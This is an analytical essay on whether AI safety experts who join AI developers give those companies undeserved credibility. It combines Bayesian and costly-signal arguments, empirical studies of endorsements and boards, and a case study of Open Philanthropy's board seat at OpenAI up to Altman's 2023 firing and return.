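Companies also choose whom to ask, and they usually announce only those who accept. A selective expert turns down 90 percent of irresponsible companies but only 40 percent of responsible ones, so outsiders who hear of her refusal should lower their belief that the company is responsible from 40 percent to about 23 percent. If they never hear of refusals, an acceptance may be weak evidence. Suppose a company asks up to ten selective experts, who decide independently, and stops when one accepts. A responsible company is almost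 certain to find someone, but an irresponsible company still has a 65 percent chance. The likelihood ratio of an announced acceptance therefore falls from 6 to about 1.5, and outsiders should raise their belief from 40 percent to only 51 percent.

A defender of influence-seeking could object that this argument treats an expert's joining as evidence of what a company is already like, whereas she joins to change it. The objection is fair, since outsiders should trust a company more if she is likely to succeed. But to justify 80 percent belief, influence-seekers would need to reform 20 of the 30 irresponsible companies they join. If they reformed one in ten, the right figure would be 46 percent.

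### Signals that cost something

Outsiders who can't tell what an expert's standards are can look instead at what the company gave up to get her. According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a signal works only if faking it leaves the sender worse off. In the simplest case, two kinds of sender would benefit equally from a signal, but one would have to give up more to send it, so only the other finds it worthwhile. One kind of sender is then more likely to send the signal, so by Bayes' rule, outsiders who see it should update their beliefs. If honest and dishonest companies can make a gesture equally easily, outsiders learn nothing from it, however much the companies give up.

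A director who can block product launches is a greater burden on a reckless company than on a careful one, because she would use that power more often. An adviser whom the company can ignore burdens both about equally, so appointing one does little to show which kind of company it is. Hendrycks, not xAI, made the sacrifice when he took a one-dollar salary there, so the salary is hardly evidence that xAI is careful.

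In October 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, which Helen Toner co-wrote while she was on OpenAI's board. The brief defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down or fail to keep their word. It described four kinds of cost:

- A company ties its hands by making a public commitment, for example to test its models, which it would be embarrassing to break.
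- Sunk costs are part of the commitment from the start, such as spending on test facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due later, as when a company accepts continuing verification.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

By these standards, most expert appointments are weak signals. A company would tie its hands if it promised to publish its safety director's dissents, because others would notice if it broke the promise. An ordinary appointment is closer to an instalment cost, because the company has to keep putting up with the expert's objections, but only until it removes her. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) gives similar examples involving whole teams. Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft closed its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its alignment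 and safety work under commercial pressure.

*Decoding Intentions* also compared two AI developers, and the comparison contributed to a dispute on OpenAI's board. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the brief praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. It said the delay suggested that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have started. The delay was a stronger signal than a statement of values, because a company that cared only about market share would have been reluctant to give up the lead.

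However, a company's past sacrifices don't bind it later. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If the critic is right, the delay was good evidence of Anthropic's priorities at the time, but not of what it would do once it could lead the field.

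Signals can also conflict. When OpenAI announced a pause over safety concerns in August 2026, Toner, by then a former director, called it a positive sign. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that several senior people had recently left the company, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year. If an expert's presence is reassuring because she would leave a reckless company, her departure ought to be worrying. How worrying it should be depends on how often such people leave for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or exhaustion, which outsiders seldom know.

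The expert's sincerity doesn't solve the problem, as the case of Google's ethics team showed. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) similarly argues that a company's ethical principles can be useless for predicting what it will do if nothing inside the company makes them binding, even when the people who drafted them are sincere.

### Do people discount an endorsement they expected?

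No study has measured how a safety expert's association with an AI developer changes anyone's trust in it. The best test of whether people update their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule comes from newspaper endorsements. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) studied how these endorsements affected voters in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections.

In their model, a newspaper receives imperfect information about which candidate is better. It endorses the Democrat if that information favours him strongly enough to pass the paper's own threshold, which is low for a left-leaning paper and high for a right-leaning one. Readers know the threshold but don't see the information. The weight they should give to a Democratic endorsement is

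φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

where p is the threshold, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the normal curve. The bottom of the fraction is the probability that the paper endorses the Democrat. The more predictable an endorsement is, the less weight it deserves. Knight and Chiang estimated that the *New York Times* was 90 percent likely to endorse Al Gore in 2000, and the *Dallas Morning News* only 17 percent likely. By their formula, a Gore endorsement from Dallas would have deserved more than seven times the weight of one from New York.

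An influence-seeking expert resembles a newspaper with a low threshold, because she says yes to companies that a selective expert would refuse.

To test the model, Knight and Chiang used daily surveys of 32,014 people, 12 percent of whom were interviewed after their newspaper had published its endorsement. They compared these people with similar readers of the same paper who were interviewed before the endorsement. They estimated that the most predictable endorsements among the country's 20 largest papers persuaded less than 1 percent of readers to switch candidates, while surprising ones, from the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, persuaded about 3 percent. When they separated the effect of an endorsement itself from the effect of its credibility, only credibility had a detectable effect.

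The result weakened when Knight and Chiang allowed for a separate trend among each newspaper's readers, and for 2000 alone they couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Still, it is good evidence that ordinary people can take an endorser's bias into account when they know about it.

It is much less clear whether they do the same for safety experts. Newspapers endorse candidates in many elections, so their readers learn their politics. Outsiders usually see an expert join only one company, and they don't know which offers she turned down. They may also think of bias as liking the company or wanting its money. An expert who joins to gain influence may have neither motive, so she can pass every ordinary test of independence even if her reasons for joining are no evidence in the company's favor.

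### Investors

Investors face a similar problem with young companies that have no track record. *You are Known by the Directors You Keep* treats reputable directors as a way for such firms to signal their quality. The idea makes sense if well-known directors protect their reputations by avoiding firms they expect to fail.

There is some evidence that investors respond to prestige. Lester, Certo and colleagues, in *Initial public offering investor valuations*, studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time and found that one element of the prestige of a company's top managers influenced how investors valued it, as did uncertainty in its business environment. Investors seem to have paid attention to boards even where the law gave them little protection. *Board of Directors and Initial Public Offerings in Unregulated Financial Markets* (2025) examined 668 share offerings on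 the Brussels Stock Exchange between 1890 and 1914 and found that valuations rose with board size up to a point, then fell. This finding concerns the number of directors rather than their eminence, so it supports the case for prestige only indirectly.

Eminent people may choose better companies or improve them with good advice, so a high valuation doesn't show that a famous name misled anyone. Their presence also depends partly on boardroom politics. Acharya and Pollock's *Shoot for the Stars?* followed 210 companies for five years after they went public between 2001 and 2004. It found that prestigious chief executives and prestigious directors viewed the recruitment of other prestigious directors differently, and that worries about losing power or status affected their views. If a company lacks a famous director because its chief executive dislikes rivals, that absence is weak evidence about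 anything else.

Another limitation of these studies is that investors in a share offering want to know whether the company will make money, whereas cover concerns whether it will endanger other people. A safety expert on the board might reassure investors that the company will avoid lawsuits and scandals, or worry them that she will delay its products. Nobody has measured which reaction is more common. A rise in the share price when she joined wouldn't show that investors thought the company was safer for the public.

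### Recruits

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expect companies with better reputations for safety to find it easier to attract the best staff and the most customers. This is a plausible argument about incentives. The surveys they mention show that most respondents worry about AI and support safety efforts, but do not show that engineers choose employers for their safety reputations.

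*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed a more relevant group, machine-learning researchers, about how much they trusted various companies, governments and international bodies to shape AI in the public interest. Each researcher rated five randomly chosen organisations from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal of trust). The survey measured how much they trusted each organisation, but not why. Testing whether experts' names affect trust would require varying the names shown to respondents, or at least running the survey before and after a well-known researcher joined or left a company.

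Recruits should be harder to fool than most outsiders. They can question future colleagues and talk to people who have left, and those who work in AI safety may know an expert well enough to know that she would have joined almost any company. But belonging to the same small field also puts them at risk of counting the same evidence twice. In the invented example, two selective experts who decide independently have a combined likelihood ratio of 36, which should raise belief from 40 to 96 percent. If the second joined only because the first had, belief should rise only to 80 percent. When a recruit sees a dozen respected researchers at one company, all twelve may have judged it independently, or eleven may have trusted the judgement of one.

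An expert can also attract recruits without making the company seem more trustworthy. Someone may want to work with her because she is good at her job and still think no better of the company. A rise in applications after she joined would therefore not prove that anyone had come to trust the company too much.

### Lawmakers

The credibility an expert lends a company could do the most damage among lawmakers, because they decide whether to regulate the company and often lack the technical knowledge to judge its work themselves. CSET warned in *Decoding Intentions* that officials may misread signals if they lack the context to assess capabilities in different areas of technology, and that companies may see costs differently from governments. A legislator might mistake a new safety committee for a serious concession when the company considers it a minor expense.

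AI developers present officials with many impressive names. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 documents about safety and related subjects from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The documents were the top 25 search results for each company, collected by July 2025. The paper uses critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that looks at how language establishes authority and power.

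Researchers found that companies drew their authority from technical expertise, ethical language, and boards, committees and networks of experts. OpenAI named the directors who led its Safety and Security Committee, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. It also named former security officials it consulted, such as Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to help the company pursue its public mission. The announcement quoted a trustee as "pleased to lend my expertise to this important work".

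Former security officials and heads of think tanks probably impress people in Washington more than they impress chatbot users. This suggests the companies were writing partly for policymakers, although De and her colleagues say they can't be certain who the intended readers were. Some of the documents also argued for light regulation. Anthropic wanted any rules to be "surgical", and Google said that self-regulation and co-regulation with government worked best in the vast majority of cases. A lawmaker who trusted the companies' internal experts would find those arguments easier to accept.

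But the study doesn't show that any lawmaker did, because De and her colleagues interpreted texts and didn't measure what readers believed. The companies also supported some outside evaluation and public transparency requirements, so they weren't simply asking officials to stay away. And announcing an expert's name is compatible with every row of the table above. A lawmaker needs to know which companies that expert would have refused to join, and a list of names and titles doesn't include that.

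No study has tested whether a safety expert's presence at a developer makes officials less inclined to regulate it. The worry that experts delay regulation in this way is reasonable, but it has no measured support.

### The public

Most people have probably never heard of any particular AI safety expert, and a few years ago they had hardly heard of the companies. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) surveyed Americans on how much confidence they had in organisations developing AI, and included a short description of OpenAI because the public didn't know it well. Whatever Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board conveyed to donors and researchers, it can't have done much directly for the company's standing with the public at that time.

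People can still respond to a role or description when they don't recognize the name. Alongside its survey of researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports figures for the American public, who gave Facebook an average trust score of 0.78 out of 3 and the Partnership on AI 1.35. Yet Facebook co-founded the Partnership, a nonprofit coalition for good practice in AI, according to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021). A respectable joint body may earn trust that its members lack. The comparison is loose because the questions about the two weren't identical and respondents needed a description of the Partnership.

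Experiments give firmer evidence about what changes people's minds, though none has tested the effect of safety experts. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Ho asked participants to judge descriptions of companies that varied across three levels each of benevolence, adherence to standards and guidelines, data quality, reliability and transparency. Transparency and benevolence mattered most. Participants preferred companies that explained their technology clearly and that sought and used public feedback. The experiment didn't vary whether a company had a prominent critic on its board, so it can't show whether having one would make people view the company more favorably.

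Consumers' response to a company can also depend on who monitors it, even if the checks are the same. In one experiment from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants read about a fictional athletic shoe company that wanted to source and manufacture its products ethically. They were told that either an AI system or a company executive monitored compliance, with the work described identically, and then rated how likely they were to buy the shoes. Across five studies, consumers responded better to AI than to people in such roles, which the paper attributes to suspicion that people have ulterior motives.

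If the public is that suspicious of insiders, a safety expert on a company's payroll may lend it less credibility than critics fear. But an executive is about the least independent person a company could choose. An established critic of the industry might arouse much less suspicion, especially if unpaid. People's stated buying intentions in an experiment about shoes are also a poor guide to whether they would accept a risk of catastrophe.

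Other researchers have studied ways to reassure people that don't depend on a particular person. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 Swiss study that used interviews and a survey to find out what users thought of certification labels for AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that independent certification could give buyers, regulators and investors a signal they can act on, as it already does in food safety and finance. In terms of Bayes' rule, a certifier has a clear advantage over an individual expert because it judges many companies. If it publishes its refusals, outsiders can learn how selective it is, much as newspaper readers learn their paper's politics.

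The public wants both internal and external checks on AI companies. JUST Capital, which studies what Americans expect of companies, chose nine kinds of AI disclosure to track in August 2026 based on the public's priorities, including board oversight. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll, published the following month, in which 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The poll didn't cover safety experts inside those companies, but if their presence has reassured the public, it hasn't persuaded many people that outside standards are unnecessary.

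## What did Open Philanthropy give and get for its seat on OpenAI's board?

Nobody has measured how an expert's name affects trust in an AI developer, so people who argue about experts' ties to developers rely mostly on individual cases. Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board is unusually well documented. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in March 2017, critics responded within weeks, and years later former directors testified under oath about how the board had worked.

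Critics and defenders of the grant often disagree because they are answering different questions. Some ask whether the seat changed what OpenAI did, others whether it led people to trust OpenAI, and others whether Open Philanthropy chose reasonably given what it knew in 2017. The seat could have been a reasonable bet even if it changed nothing, and it could have improved some of OpenAI's decisions while also bringing the company more credit than it deserved.

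### The terms of the grant

Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it liked. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed this wider partnership.

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted best. A reckless laboratory could have met all these criteria, so if Open Philanthropy had used no others, its choice would have been weak evidence that OpenAI was responsible.

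But Open Philanthropy also described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself, and gave their shared values as a reason for preferring OpenAI as a partner. It expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial even without the partnership. A reader could fairly take this as a qualified recommendation. Open Philanthropy recalled that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. It no longer knew of any clear disagreements but expected that more might arise.

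Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' opinions to judge which laboratories were most important, though it didn't say which advisers it meant.

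OpenAI staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation before it was published. Grantmakers can have good reasons for allowing this, such as catching factual errors, but it also lets the recipient object to criticism. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI asked for any changes.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and how much it still agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing those risks, or whether Open Philanthropy was tangibly helping it to become one.

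Those were good questions, and Open Philanthropy was better placed than anyone to answer them. But it hadn't promised to publish its answers, and the grant page still contained none in April 2024. Outsiders know about the results only from scattered comments, interviews and court testimony.

### Did OpenAI want the money or the endorsement?

Some observers thought Open Philanthropy had got its seat cheaply, because $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced. Hoffman argued instead that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. One participant in the discussion remembered people on another website calling it a slap in the face for the Machine Intelligence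 Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety nonprofit that had received a sixtieth as much.

Commenters replied that OpenAI had no obvious need for legitimacy because it had famous founders, seemed fully funded and was hiring the people it wanted. One had objected that nobody seemed to be concluding from the grant that OpenAI took safety seriously. Others suggested that the grant might be a trial that Open Philanthropy would extend if it went well, or a compromise between people at OpenAI with different priorities. Hoffman answered that several of the proposed alternatives would mean someone had misled the public about the deal, and preferred to judge Open Philanthropy by the reasons it had given.

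One commenter also questioned the 3 percent figure, because the $1 billion had only been pledged. Tax filings later proved the commenter right. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) found that the nonprofit received only $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, which makes Open Philanthropy's share about 22 percent. OpenAI (2024) gave similar totals, with less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

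The money also came when OpenAI needed it. The first $10 million was more than OpenAI's 2017 cloud computing bill of $7.9 million. Late that year, Musk withheld funding during a dispute over control of the organisation. The investor Reid Hoffman (not the blogger with the same surname) covered salaries and operations.

So the argument that OpenAI must have received an endorsement in exchange for the seat fails, because its main premise was that the price was low. OpenAI may have wanted an endorsement as well, but the size of the grant doesn't show that it did. Hoffman had anticipated this possibility, and thought that if the grant was large enough to matter, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that was making AI more dangerous. That is a more ordinary complaint than legitimation, since Gardner, Lepora and Goodin would all count funding a developer's work as a contribution,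 whatever its effect on the developer's reputation.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who is Open Philanthropy's main funder, rejected the complaint in 2023. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI needed the grant to get started at effectively zero. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm. Alternatively, the first donors might have given more.

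Moskovitz is clearly right that OpenAI would have started, since it already existed. A critic objected that the more important question was whether it would have achieved enough by 2019 to attract Microsoft's investment of about $1 billion. The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose that each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. An organisation that can afford n experiments then has the following chance of at least one success:

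1 − 0.99ⁿ

This example uses an invented cost and invented odds of success for each experiment. If OpenAI really had $1 billion to spend, it was almost certain to succeed with or without Open Philanthropy. If it had only the $103 million that other donors gave, the grant raised its chance of success from about 64 percent to about 74 percent. The grant's effect therefore depends heavily on whether the other pledges were real.

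Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He replied that OpenAI wouldn't have needed a result that impressed Microsoft, because it could have survived by raising another $30 million at any valuation. He had seen investors fund a pure research laboratory based on an exciting story and some small milestones. This is a good reply, but he was less convincing when he suggested that OpenAI could have drawn on its founders' pledges, since Musk had withheld money and donors ended up giving less than a seventh of the promised $1 billion.

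Moskovitz doubted that the grant had sped up AI development and hoped that it had slowed it down. If the grant postponed the creation of the for-profit arm, it may have delayed some commercial pressure on OpenAI. Moskovitz had an obvious stake in this conclusion, but he was also one of the few people who had seen the correspondence.

### What Karnofsky did with the seat

Moskovitz was more cautious about what Open Philanthropy had gained. He wrote that it is hard to establish what difference one director made on any board, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. In general terms, he said, Karnofsky had kept room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time thinking about them.

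This is a modest claim compared with the 2017 plan, under which Karnofsky would help oversee all of OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Moskovitz didn't name a decision that would have gone differently without Karnofsky. A director who persuades colleagues in private may leave no evidence for outsiders to find, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that Karnofsky had no influence. But without examples, people who defend the grant by citing its influence are asking others to take that influence on trust.

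Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel before the events of November 2023. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and guessed that it cared more about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. The grant was also partly a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. His verdict is garbled in the published transcript, but he seems to have counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

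His comparison with a hypothetical replacement is important but almost impossible to check. If he was right that OpenAI was more careful than its likely replacement, that would be a reason to think well of OpenAI, but it would count in favor of the board seat only if his presence helped make OpenAI more careful.

One defender of the grant pointed to a more concrete achievement, OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to alignment over four years. Others replied that this would be a tiny fraction of what OpenAI would have by the end of that period. Karnofsky had left the board two years before the promise, and nothing public connects him with it. The promise also didn't last. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company decided to disband both her team and the one responsible for the alignment project, The Mendocino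 Voice (2026) reported.

### The directors who came after

Open Philanthropy's right to a seat lapsed after the initial three years. In November 2023, Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, started a debate by asking what effective altruists should learn from their dealings with OpenAI. One person replied that nobody had noticed or cared when the arrangement ended, and that confirming this had required writing to Open Philanthropy.

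Karnofsky nevertheless stayed until 2021. He left because of a conflict of interest, as his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a rival developer that her brother Dario leads. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year and seems to have been his intended successor. By then Open Philanthropy no longer had any right to choose a director, so its influence depended on people who shared its concerns.

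Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in November 2018. She testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman that she had been "cautiously optimistic" at first. She believed that OpenAI was devoted to its mission and that its structure would help it resist pressure from investors. But the structure would work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and she came to doubt that they did.

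Toner testified that she learned OpenAI had released ChatGPT when she saw screenshots on Twitter, according to courtroom coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little about what was going on. She had concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) also reported her saying that OpenAI routinely failed to tell directors about major developments.

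Another director, Shivon Zilis, supported this part of Toner's account, testifying that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about a release on that scale without any communication with the board. Zilis was close to Musk, who was suing the company, but Toner wasn't, and both say the directors learned of the release too late.

The release of ChatGPT was probably the most consequential product decision OpenAI had made. Directors can't influence a decision they hear about afterwards, however much they know about safety. By late 2022, then, a seat on the board no longer guaranteed a say in OpenAI's most important decisions. Karnofsky may have been better informed, because he served when OpenAI was smaller and had less to sell.

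### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner's public criticism of OpenAI put her seat on its board at risk. The paper on costly signals that she had co-written for CSET compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and then its chief scientist, later testified that he found the paper a strange thing for a director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and he supported doing so at least at one point.

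According to Dai, Toner apologised to OpenAI. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman had also misled another director by saying that McCauley intended to remove Toner.

Many boards would object, as Sutskever did, if a member publicly praised a competitor. He can't have been hostile to safety work, since he was helping to lead OpenAI's largest alignment project. But OpenAI's directors governed a nonprofit. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, explained that directors of a nonprofit must be faithful to its mission. OpenAI's mission was to make sure AI benefits everyone, and an honest comparison of how two developers handle safety could serve that mission even if it embarrassed the company.

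Toner's critics could also question her independence. During the deposition, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's with Daniela Amodei and so with Anthropic. Eddy then turned to the paper and seemed to imply that its praise for Anthropic wasn't impartial, though nothing in the transcript shows that these ties affected what Toner wrote.

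Much the same personal ties had made the partnership attractive in 2017, when Open Philanthropy expected its existing relationships with OpenAI staff to help the two organisations talk productively. After some of those staff left to start a rival, OpenAI could treat criticism from anyone in the same circle as partisan. A funder that seeks influence through friends may therefore find its honest objections taken less seriously later.

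### Five days in November 2023

According to Toner, the attempt to remove Altman began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about him. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make them disappear.

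On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* the following month that the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). In a longer interview the next May, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024).

The directors' distrust was still related to safety. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. A board can't judge whether the company's precautions are adequate if it can't believe its chief executive. But this problem is harder to explain to employees and the press than a specific dangerous act, and the directors didn't explain it well in November 2023.

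*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a letter in which nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had assured them it would have jobs for everyone. The signatories told the directors that they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to consider safety.

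Sutskever recalled a meeting in which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. This could be true in principle for a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity, and Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances. But he firmly disagreed at the time, as presumably did most of the people whose jobs were at stake. Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

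One explanation is that the directors never had the power they appeared to have. They could legally dismiss Altman, but Microsoft and the staff could rebuild the company around him elsewhere. The long reply to Dai similarly argued that the directors had only the power Altman had given them, because he had co-founded OpenAI, designed its unusual structure and helped to choose them.

Another explanation is that they used their power badly. Sutskever thought they had rushed because they lacked board experience. He also admitted to relying on second-hand information. Most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he hadn't checked some of her claims with the people involved. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her, but she wanted him back because the board had not followed a transparent process that people could trust.

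Both explanations are probably partly right. A more skilful board would probably have failed too if the problem was that the company could simply move. But if the directors failed because they were unprepared, a safety-minded funder should choose directors with more experience of corporate conflict. Dai suggested that the directors could have sought expert advice on corporate politics, asked for more power early on and planned for a confrontation. Better preparation might well have kept more of the staff on their side, but it wouldn't have removed Microsoft's offer.

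The exact causes of the firing remain in dispute. An independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Zilis complained that the firm that carried out the review hadn't told the public what really happened. The trial didn't settle the matter either, because the judge dismissed Musk's claims after accepting a jury's finding that he had brought them too late (KTVU, *Live updates*).

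*AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*, the two former directors' article in *The Economist* (Toner and McCauley, 2024), argued against leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Toner and McCauley had more relevant experience than almost anyone, because they had used their legal power to dismiss a developer's chief executive and lost the dispute that followed. But one failure at one company is limited evidence about the whole industry, and blaming self-governance is more comfortable for them than blaming their own preparation.

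Even so, their conclusion casts doubt on Open Philanthropy's original plan, which depended on improving a developer from within. If they are right, directors like them can't do enough without laws to back them up. But they could make that case with authority only because they had served on the board. Their public account of how little the board was told may be more useful than anything they achieved as directors.

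### Did the seat make people trust OpenAI?

Dai thought that effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility without good reason to trust him, and had then generally avoided criticising him or OpenAI. Other critics argued that the partnership gave Altman moral legitimacy among people who might otherwise have denounced the company, and made them easier to recruit. On this account, Open Philanthropy protected OpenAI mainly by keeping potential critics quiet.

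This is plausible, because a movement is less likely to attack a company when one of its main funders is that company's partner. But there are other explanations for the silence. Some people thought OpenAI was doing good, others hoped to work there, and some former employees had signed agreements not to disparage it. Nobody knows how many critics would have spoken up if Open Philanthropy had not partnered with OpenAI.

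The critics also disagree about Altman's motives. Some suspect that he wanted effective altruists on his side while OpenAI was small, and moved against them once he no longer needed them. The reply to Dai argued that he had sincerely wanted a board that could fire him, and regretted it only when OpenAI became far more valuable than anyone had expected. It pointed out that he could have found $30 million himself, and that OpenAI's odd structure brought it confusion and bad publicity. OpenAI could have gained cover whatever Altman's motives were.

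Campbell, a safety employee at OpenAI, testified that after Altman's return she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She therefore saw the old board's expertise as a protection, but she is only one witness, and Musk's lawyers had called her. The staff letter suggests that most of her colleagues felt differently and weren't staying at OpenAI out of confidence in Toner and McCauley, since they were ready to leave unless the same directors resigned.

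There is too little evidence from Karnofsky's years to tell whether OpenAI deserved whatever trust the seat brought it. The case is clearer for 2022. Someone who saw Toner's and McCauley's names on the board might reasonably have assumed that they would hear about a major release in advance and could object to it. The testimony shows that this was false, so anyone who felt safer because of it was misled, although neither director intended that.

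Toner and McCauley knew how little the board was told, and the public didn't. Under Donohue's account of complicity, their silence would count against them. In their defence, directors usually owe the organisation confidentiality. Speaking out would also probably have ended the influence they still hoped to use, since colleagues had discussed removing Toner over a far milder criticism. They eventually used that influence and lost their seats as a result.

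Open Philanthropy could have made it harder from the start for outsiders to mistake its partnership with OpenAI for approval. Dai proposed that effective altruists should have made their support explicitly and publicly conditional on being free to criticise OpenAI, even as directors, and should then have criticised it often enough to remind people of that freedom. Christiano (2026) took a simpler precaution when he became a director in September 2026, nine years after Open Philanthropy had disclosed its ties to him. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

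### Was it a reasonable choice in 2017?

The outcome in November 2023 doesn't show that the original decision was a mistake, because good decisions can turn out badly. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit, ChatGPT was more than five years away, and OpenAI's leaders said they worried about the same risks as Open Philanthropy. The grant's defenders can also argue that Open Philanthropy forecast OpenAI's importance well, since by 2023 few people doubted that OpenAI was as important as Open Philanthropy had thought it might become.

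Open Philanthropy also said openly that it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect, so the absence of a large effect is roughly what it should have expected. One critic estimated that $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of MIRI for about a decade. But Open Philanthropy's reasoning implies that such a group would have had much less influence than a leading developer.

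However, critics such as Hoffman saw some of the dangers at the time and warned about them. Commercial pressure was also foreseeable. By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need far more capital than they had planned, perhaps billions of dollars a year. Open Philanthropy may not have known this when it recommended the grant, but Karnofsky was already a director late that year when OpenAI's leaders and Musk decided to create a for-profit company.

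He could in principle have responded by making further payments depend on how the new company was governed, because Open Philanthropy paid its $30 million in three yearly instalments, the last in 2019. Whether he tried isn't public. If he did, and if the limits OpenAI placed on its for-profit arm are partly due to him, the grant may have achieved much more than Moskovitz's modest description suggests.

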